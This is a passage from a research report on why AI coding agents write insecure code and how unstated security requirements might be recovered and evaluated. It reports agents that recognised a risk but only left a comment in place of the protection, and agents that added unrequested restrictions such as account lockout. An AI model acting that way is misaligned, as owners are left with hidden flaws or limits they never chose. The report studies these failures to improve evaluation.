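The guidance was also not very specific, since it only listed the task's CWE entries and asked the agent to pay attention to them. An entry about response times would have been a strong hint for Django's password check, but one such as "incorrect authorization" indicates only that permissions matter, not who should have them or which function is missing a check. An agent given that entry could still know no more than before about what access rule the project's developers wanted.

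When the agent chose the likely weaknesses itself, it picked about seven per task from a list of all the types in the benchmark, and on average only about one was correct. Even so, it often identified the right weakness and still failed to prevent it. Its picks included 56% of the target weaknesses in solutions that worked but were insecure, compared with 67% in secure solutions. The agent also solved fewer tasks, possibly because the extra instructions distracted it from building the feature.

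Lack of skill probably explains much of this. Endor Labs later gave a series of agents a general security reminder on nearly the same tasks. In Claude Code, the joint pass rate was 6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 37% with Claude Fable 5.1. Both models received the same information, so missing information can't have caused the failures that the newer one avoided.

Other studies also include security reminders in what looks like an ordinary baseline. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models on writing Chrome browser extensions from functional descriptions. Depending on the model, 18% to 50% of the extensions contained a dangerous flow of data, such as one that exposed cookies to untrusted code. The standing instructions for every run asked for an extension that "works correctly and securely". The rates therefore describe models that had a security reminder,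 and they can't show whether it helped because there was no comparison group without one.

The largest reported gain from specific guidance comes from Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*. They wrote pairs of prompts in nine programming languages, and security guidance reduced the vulnerability rates of eight models by 37% to 45%. In the one pair they print, both prompts ask for secure code, and the second adds a list of Python-specific risks.

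However, the two prompts in a pair don't always ask for the same task. Some prompts ask for something that conflicts with secure practice, such as switching off the check that a web server's certificate is genuine, and Ma and colleagues rewrote these to remove the conflict. The improvement therefore partly reflects a change to the request, which the original requester might not accept.

In that group, up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable when the prompt included the guidance. The guidance may not have caused all of these changes, because the two outputs in each pair were separate random samples and some would have differed even with identical prompts. The net effect, a 12-point drop in the share of vulnerable outputs, is more informative.

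### Replaying 70 real vulnerabilities

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of a request's wording using 70 vulnerabilities from their audit of deployed applications. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, either by going back to an earlier version or by removing the flawed code. They then wrote a request for the same functionality, ran an agent, and read the code it wrote to see whether the same or a similar flaw had returned.

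The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Three runs per configuration for each vulnerability made 1,680 runs in total. The last column covers the 22 vulnerabilities the audit attributed to "hidden security rules", meaning requirements the user hadn't stated.

| Change from the baseline | Flaw returned, all runs | Flaw returned, hidden rules |
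|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Asks for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Adds a set of security instructions to the agent program | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Uses a stronger model | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Uses a weaker model | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |

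Adding "ready for production" to the request cut hidden-rule failures from 16 of 66 runs to 4, even though the phrase doesn't mention security or any particular rule. The agent could evidently infer most of these rules. Most of the 658 flaws in the audit's largest category may therefore come from requirements that the request left out but the agent could have inferred.

The phrase does, however, tell the agent that real people will use the program, which rules out policies that might be reasonable for a demonstration on one laptop. For flaws that came from designing for a demo, the rate fell from 31.0% to 11.9%. The experiment can't show whether the rate fell because the agent tried harder or because it had learned what the application was for. A requester can ask for more effort or say what the application is for without knowing anything about security.

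Asking the agent to review its work had no effect on whether its code followed the hidden rules. A request for a review doesn't specify what to look for, and an agent that overlooked malicious input when writing the code may overlook it again during the review.

Each of the 70 tasks had led to a vulnerability before, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary requests. Deng and colleagues also looked only for the original flaw, so a run could count as a success even if it introduced a different vulnerability or left the feature unfinished. In 123 of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and configuration, the three identical runs didn't all have the same outcome.

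### When the agent had noted the risk

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk in the record of its work. Often it wrote a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of adding the protection.

In these runs, the agent had the information that the code was dangerous. The true share could be higher than 20.7%, because an agent may recognise a risk without writing it down, so the other runs can't be counted as cases where the agent missed the risk.

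An agent can act securely and still warn the owner. If the request doesn't specify whether guests may open a file, the agent can reasonably choose the stricter option and tell the owner. But if it only leaves a comment that passwords need hashing before launch, a default requirement remains unmet, and a vibe coder who doesn't read the code won't see the comment. Deng and colleagues propose that agent programs refuse to finish a task while such a risk is unresolved.

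The added security instructions cut failures to extend a new protection to older code from 13.3% to 3.3%. But "forgotten obligations", such as a postponed password check, occurred in 28.6% of runs with or without the instructions. Each figure rests on ten vulnerabilities or fewer, so the difference only suggests that checklists have limits for this problem.

### Giving the agent a list of requirements

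Farinha tested a more systematic addition, a program that an agent can query for security requirements. The program matches the words of the task to a catalogue of them and returns the entries that seem to apply. Many entries are little more than a title, such as "general validation of external input", and none contains a ready-made solution.

On 59 Python tasks from the benchmark DualGauge, the share of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% when the request included security requirements. The largest improvement was in preventing log injection, where the model went from passing none of nine tests to passing all nine. Models on CWEval and in Veracode's tests had almost always failed to prevent log injection, but Opus 4.7's improvement suggests that those failures were probably not due to a lack of skill.

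The result fits Farinha's view that nobody had given the models the requirements, but it doesn't mean that the requester withheld anything. The catalogue program's only input was the text of the task. If a lookup on that text can produce the requirements, a well-informed agent could have produced them too.

The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from the list. The agent's instructions to load security guidance and apply it amount to a general reminder, and no comparison group on DualGauge received only a reminder. Thirty-three of the 59 tasks had also appeared in trial runs while the instructions were still changing.

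BaxBench allows a rough comparison. With the list, 18 of Claude Opus 4.5's 21 working solutions (86%) withstood all the attacks, compared with 17 of 26 (65%) without it. In the leaderboard results for the same model, the rate with a general reminder was 78%. On 21 solutions, the difference between 78% and 86% is less than two solutions.

The joint pass rate did not improve significantly on either benchmark, rising from 12 to 18 of 59 tasks on DualGauge and from 17 to 18 of 28 on BaxBench. Stricter code often failed the functional tests, partly because the tests used arbitrary values such as the password `pass1`. But the agent also chose some of the strictness itself. In one BaxBench task, the login page rejected any request with an unexpected field. The test sent the user's name along with the email address and password, so valid users could not log in.

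A ready-made list of security requirements can lead a model to make choices that belong to the application's owner. Of the 28 applications written with the list, 16 limited how often a client could send requests, 21 turned off automatic interface documentation, and five locked accounts after failed logins. None of the 28 baseline applications did any of these. Each measure can be sensible, but account lockout also lets a stranger shut out any user whose name they know, and an owner might want public documentation. BaxBench doesn't score these additions, whether they are useful or unwanted.

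### Why more detail both helps and harms

In the replay experiment, the detailed technical request made flaws return more often for all seven failure modes. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' traces that the agents followed such instructions more literally and relied less on their own judgement about security.

The instructions may also have carried over parts of the original design. The researchers wrote the requests by hand, knowing what had gone wrong in the application. The requests did not reveal the security criterion, but a request can steer an agent towards a flaw without mentioning it. For instance, a request to keep login tokens in the browser's storage rules out safer options. Similarly, in LSCBench, code written from the most detailed descriptions, those for single functions, was slightly less secure than code written from the broadest ones.

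In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They treated a prompt as a requirements document and wrote four versions of each of 165 small Python tasks. The best version is complete and precise, as an expert engineer might write it. The next two leave out progressively more, and the worst is a novice's request with gaps and contradictions. None of the four mentions security. Ten models wrote the code, and an automated review checked the solutions that worked against an expert template for each weakness.

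| Type of weakness | Best prompts | Slight gaps | Larger gaps | Gaps and contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Failure of protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection and similar flaws | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |

The two studies added different kinds of detail. Wang's team described what the program should do and deliberately left out how to do it, whereas the replay experiment's detailed prompt contained technical instructions. Describing the behaviour more fully leaves an agent less to guess, while technical instructions make decisions for it, including some it might have made more safely than the requester.

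Adding detail to the prompts did not reduce injection flaws, even when the detail included no technical instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a clear description leads a model to the most direct implementation, which for a database query may mean pasting the user's text into the command. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the results.

The contrast between access control and injection fits the division between application-specific and default requirements. Preventing injection is a default requirement, and it is just as clear when the request is vague. Access rules depend on the owner, so a vaguer request leaves more of them unspecified. A complete description of who can do what is a security policy, even without the word "security".

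That makes the 49.8% hard to interpret. Reviewers used the same template for a task at every level, so they could fail code for breaking a rule that the vaguest prompt had omitted or contradicted. Some of that code may violate only one of several policies consistent with the request, in which case the request doesn't settle whether the code is secure. The rise from 13.6% to 27.8% is better evidence about omissions, because the prompts behind the 27.8% have gaps but not the severe contradictions of the worst prompts. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also much older than today's.

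None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling an agent the owner's policy, because they used general reminders, named categories of weakness and a catalogue of standard requirements. A direct test would give agents the request for an expenses page with and without the sentence "only managers may see the expenses". If they restricted the page only when the sentence was included, they had lacked information without it, and it would be unfair to count an open page as a failure when the request left the sentence out.

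## Can a checkable specification be recovered from an informal request?

An evaluator can fail an expenses page that anyone can open only if somebody has written down that access is limited to managers. Most requests don't state this kind of rule. Researchers have tried to recover the missing requirements by generating tests or formal statements from the request, comparing the request with catalogues of known weaknesses, inferring the policy from existing code, and asking the user. Some of these methods find default requirements without the owner's help. Somebody still has to confirm application-specific requirements, and that person may not understand what they are confirming.

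### From tests to proofs

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) defines the term as translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Tests take the least effort to produce, and each one specifies the correct output for one input. A postcondition is more general because it states what must be true of a function's result for every input. Richer specifications let a verifier prove that the code is correct. The most complete ones contain enough detail for a tool to generate the code from them.

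TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, uses tests to clarify what the user wants. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", a model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which they give different outputs. It might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. If the user marks that output as wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

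The same approach could produce useful questions about access. If one candidate lets guests open a shared file and another doesn't, the user can say which is right. But the approach produces no question when all the candidates make the same omission, as they usually would with log injection.

Model-written postconditions can also miss bugs. They caught about one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from large Java projects. For the archive importer, a model might write "every file in the archive appears in the user's folder". The flawed version also satisfies this when the archive is harmless. To write a useful postcondition, the model has to think of requiring that "nothing outside the folder has changed".

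Of the results Lahiri surveys, only those from 3DGen directly concern a security property. 3DGen translates the prose of internet standards into a specialised language, from which a compiler generates code that reads network messages. It has covered 20 formats, and the generated code is provably memory-safe, so a malformed message can't make it read past the end of an array. That guarantee comes from the language and the compiler, whose designers made memory safety a default requirement for every format. An internet standard is also far more precise than a vibe coder's request.

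### What the user means and what the specification says

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give a formal account of this gap. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept, *s* a formal specification, and ⟦*s*⟧ the set of programs that satisfy it. If *s* is a faithful translation of a good description, then:

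*U* ⊆ ⟦*s*⟧

A verifier can show that a program *p* is in ⟦*s*⟧, but the user needs *p* to be in *U*, and no computer can check that because *U* exists only in the user's mind. The choices that *p* makes but *s* does not specify, written *p* \ *s*, remain unchecked. Councilman and colleagues propose describing these choices in plain terms and asking the user to accept or reject them.

Their example request, "create a file at /some/path", leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions. The last two are security decisions that any program has to make somehow. Two people could type the same request with different sets *U* in mind, so the set *P(r)* can contain more than one policy.

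The verifier Astrogator checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. Its specifications read almost like English, so that people who can't program can check them. Six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). However, the researchers wrote the specifications by hand, and no user reviewed the choices left open. The experiment therefore tests the verifier but not whether anyone can recover a specification from a request.

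Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from a single request to copy a file from one path to another. The researchers meant both paths to be on the remote server, but all six models copied the file from the controlling machine instead. Astrogator accepted these programs because the result would be right if the two machines held the same file. It reported that assumption, so a user could have rejected it. A method that detects ambiguity only when candidate programs disagree would probably have missed this one.

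Seven other programs did what the specification required and also did something harmful, such as overwriting a file that they should have created only if it was missing. Astrogator has to allow extra actions because correct programs also do things that nobody mentioned, such as installing a tool they need. Many vulnerabilities, including the archive importer's, are harmful extra behaviour.

### Security tests as specifications

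A security test can state a requirement more concretely than prose. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models 31 small Python tasks from CWEval and two other benchmarks. Each task had visible and hidden tests of both functionality and security, and the hidden tests used different kinds of input or attack from the visible ones. Some runs gave the model only the task description, and others also included all the visible tests.

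With the visible tests, the joint pass rate on the hidden tests rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. It rose in seven combinations and fell in two. With so few tasks, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Passing the visible tests was weaker evidence of security when the model had seen them in advance.

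| What the model saw first | Programs that passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 of 465 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description and all visible tests | 389 of 465 | 73 (18.8%) |

The tests still helped overall, raising the number of programs that passed both sets from 201 to 316. But some programs handled the examples without meeting the general requirement. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but failed when an address had many subdomains, included login details or used encoded separators.

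Liang and colleagues also returned failed visible tests to the models and allowed up to two revisions. The revisions repaired many programs, but this method can't help when no visible test fails. On one benchmark, all 55 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the model received no feedback, but 18.2% of the programs failed a hidden test.

An evaluator can tell the agent the requirement and keep some attacks hidden. Stating the requirement avoids penalising the agent for violating an unstated policy, and hiding some attacks prevents it from writing code that blocks only the listed ones. But somebody has to know the requirement before writing tests for either the listed or the hidden attacks.

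### Inferring what a description leaves out

*Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to infer missing security requirements automatically for code that describes computer chips. Functional descriptions of chips often leave out security because designers record it elsewhere. For example, the designers of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, list its 283 countermeasures in configuration files separate from the functional descriptions. A vibe coder, by contrast, usually has no separate record of security requirements.

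Consider a module that encrypts data and keeps the key in a register, a small storage element that later operations reuse. The description specifies the encrypted output but not that the module should erase the key afterwards. The researchers' system, RTL-Obliger, finds such omissions as follows:

1. A language model turns the description into a graph of the module's storage elements and operations, using a fixed set of labels such as "register", "reusable" and "secret".
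2. A conventional program compares the graph with patterns based on CWE entries. If a secret enters a reusable register and nothing clears it at the end, the program reports the missing protection and names the register.
3. A language model removes reports that don't apply to the design.
4. The model writes the module from the functional description and then revises it to add the protections.

The test set had 98 designs, each in four languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Averaged over five models, 61.6% of RTL-Obliger's modules passed both the functional and the security tests, compared with 19.0% for models given only the description. Two earlier methods that retrieve general security knowledge for the model reached 49.6% and 51.4%. The pattern comparison mattered most, and when a language model proposed the protections instead, the share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's modules that passed both tests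 fell from 57.8% to 49.7%.

RTL-Obliger never found the relevant weakness in 21.2% of the failures. In 73.2%, it passed requirements to the model, but the final code still failed a test. So finding the requirements was the smaller problem, although the patterns covered the same five families of weakness that the benchmark tests.

The method also depends on its first step, in which the language model labels each piece of data as secret, internal or public. These labels can't be read from a catalogue. An encryption key is easy to label, but nothing in a request for a login page determines the label for usernames. If the model picks the wrong label, every later step can work correctly and still produce the wrong requirement.

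### Recovering an access policy

Catalogues help even less with access rules. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* found that AI-written repairs failed most often by getting the content of the missing check wrong, which suggests that reconstructing the intended policy is the hardest part of the repair.

One approach is to look for the policy in an existing project's code, comments and documentation. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write access policies from this material, and had models from other developers use it to write test requests with expected answers. Across 228 projects, the policies and the tests agreed on 76% to nearly 100% of requests, depending on the policy language.

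Agreement between models doesn't show that the application's owner would accept a policy. In a photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one named user view a particular album. The generated policy let any logged-in user view it, and it passed every test that the other models wrote. Mostofa and colleagues consider this a sensible generalisation, and the album's name, "DoePublicPhotos", supports that reading. But the developers might have meant to admit only that user. Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that the policy and the tests may share errors because both are based on the same evidence. In a vibe-coded application, an agent has also written most of that evidence.

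Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, start from written requirements and involve a reviewer. In their example, a musician wants band members and the producer to be able to download tracks, except those under embargo. AutoCedar proposes one small rule at a time, in plain English next to the sentence it came from, and the reviewer approves or rejects it. The approved rules determine two limits:

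- The **floor** contains every request that the final policy must allow.
- The **ceiling** contains every request that the final policy may allow.

If the document doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. If the list is complete, the floor and ceiling are the same, and the policy must match them exactly. Otherwise, requests between the two remain open, which corresponds to "no verdict" in this report's definition. A solver then checks the finished policy against the floor and ceiling for every possible request, whereas tests check only a sample.

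In 200 test cases, 89.0% of AutoCedar's policies were equivalent to the reference policy, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another 19 of its policies passed every check but were still wrong, because the solver checked them against a specification with an incorrect floor or ceiling. In 16 of those, the only error was a floor that included access the reference policy denied. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

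Errors also occur when the owner has stated the policy clearly. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but whose translation gives access to the whole record. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a system that splits each sentence into parts and tests the result achieved 50.3% correct coverage on 372 written policies, compared with 15.3% when a model was asked for the rules in a single step.

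### Do agents ask the right questions?

An agent can also ask the user to clarify the request before writing the code. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this on incomplete versions of SWE-bench tasks. Interaction with a user improved performance by up to 74% over runs without it, but the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that, among earlier methods, agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, which asks when sample programs behave differently, raises many unnecessary ones. The paper's own method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same language model.

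*SWE-Clar* (2026) simulates the client with an agent that has the full requirements, much as the password researchers used scripted answers. A supervising agent checks that each reply is accurate and doesn't go beyond the question. The benchmark gives one score for the information the coding agent gathered and another for the software it built, and an evaluation of access policies could do the same.

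There is little evidence yet on whether clarifying questions improve security. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), which presents a coding assistant that asks them, leaves this to further study. Its simulated user is another language model. The client in SWE-Clar has the complete requirements, but a real owner may never have thought about the question.

### Who can confirm the answer?

Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and Councilman and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Only the user can say what they want, but confirming a specification also requires understanding what it permits. The owner of the document-sharing site can decide whether guests may read the files, but may not know whether a YAML loader is safe or a password hash is slow enough.

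Experts also approve faulty specifications. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers labelled a specification for finding the shared elements of two lists "strong", even though a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Mostofa and colleagues cite a 2023 incident in which Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data by attaching an access token to a download link. The researchers had meant to share one dataset, but the token gave full control of the storage account.

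Studies of human confirmation have mostly recruited people with technical training. TiCoder's participants were professional developers. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) recruited 41 people, including graduate students and software engineers, for a study of policy auditing. The participants rated their experience with Amazon's access rules at about three out of five. But according to Deng and colleagues, many agents leave security review to users who have taken little part in the technical work. Such users might approve whatever policy the agent shows them.

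Questions about consequences, such as whether someone who leaves the team can still open its files, are easier to answer than questions about rules because they require no knowledge of access-control languages. But the owner of a small clinic may still not know which staff the law allows to read a patient's file.

### Standards, questions and refusals

An evaluator who can't assume a fully informed owner can fill the gaps in three ways. The table shows what the evaluator could check on the document-sharing site using each one.

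| Approach | What becomes checkable | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a published standard | Archive paths, injection, password storage, and whether the server checks permissions at all | Who should have permission |
| Ask the owner a few questions | Guest access, former members' access, link expiry | Anything nobody thought to ask |
| Refuse the most permissive reading | Whether people outside every narrower reading are kept out | The choice among the narrower readings |

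**Adopting a standard** requires no input from the owner and suits default requirements. Deng and colleagues propose turning recurring unstated requirements, such as permission checks on the server, into rules that the agent program enforces at every stage. Farinha points out that the US government's Secure Software Development Framework already calls for organisations to define security requirements and design their software to meet them. If the evaluator gives the agent the standard, violating it breaches a stated requirement, so nobody has to argue about what the request implied. The evaluator can also add numbers that the standard omits, such as a maximum upload size. However, a long standard can lead an agent to add restrictions that the owner may not want, as in Farinha's experiment.

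**Asking the owner** is the only one of these approaches that can establish an application-specific policy. For the document-sharing site, four questions would settle most of the open cases:

- Can guests open the team's files?
- Do people who leave the team keep their access?
- Can a member share a file with somebody outside the team?
- When, if ever, should a link stop working?

Each answer gives the evaluator something to test, usually in a single run. AutoCedar's question about whether a list is complete is especially useful, because a "yes" means that any unlisted access is a breach. In a benchmark, a simulated owner can give the answers, but the result then applies only to users who know what they want.

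**Refusing the most permissive reading** works when nobody is available to answer. If "their team" could mean current members, members and guests, or anyone who has ever belonged, the agent would rule out the last reading, and a test could check that former members can't open the files. The test wouldn't settle whether guests can open them. A stricter rule would deny any access that the user's request doesn't clearly grant, just as Cedar, the policy language that AutoCedar uses, denies every access request that no rule allows. The evaluator could then fail any code that lets guests in.

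Most of AutoCedar's mistakes granted too much access, which gives some support to a rule of denying access when in doubt. Owners also tend to notice blocked access sooner than open access, as with Lovable's databases. But Mostofa and colleagues note that wrongly denying access can have serious consequences in health care. The evaluator must tell the agent about the rule in advance. Otherwise, failing code because it admits guests would impose the evaluator's own preference.

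An evaluator can combine these approaches by taking default requirements from a standard, asking who may do what, and refusing any access the answers don't cover. But some choices have no safer option, such as whether to erase deleted documents at once or keep them for years. For these, the evaluator needs the owner's answer or has to leave the requirement out of the score.
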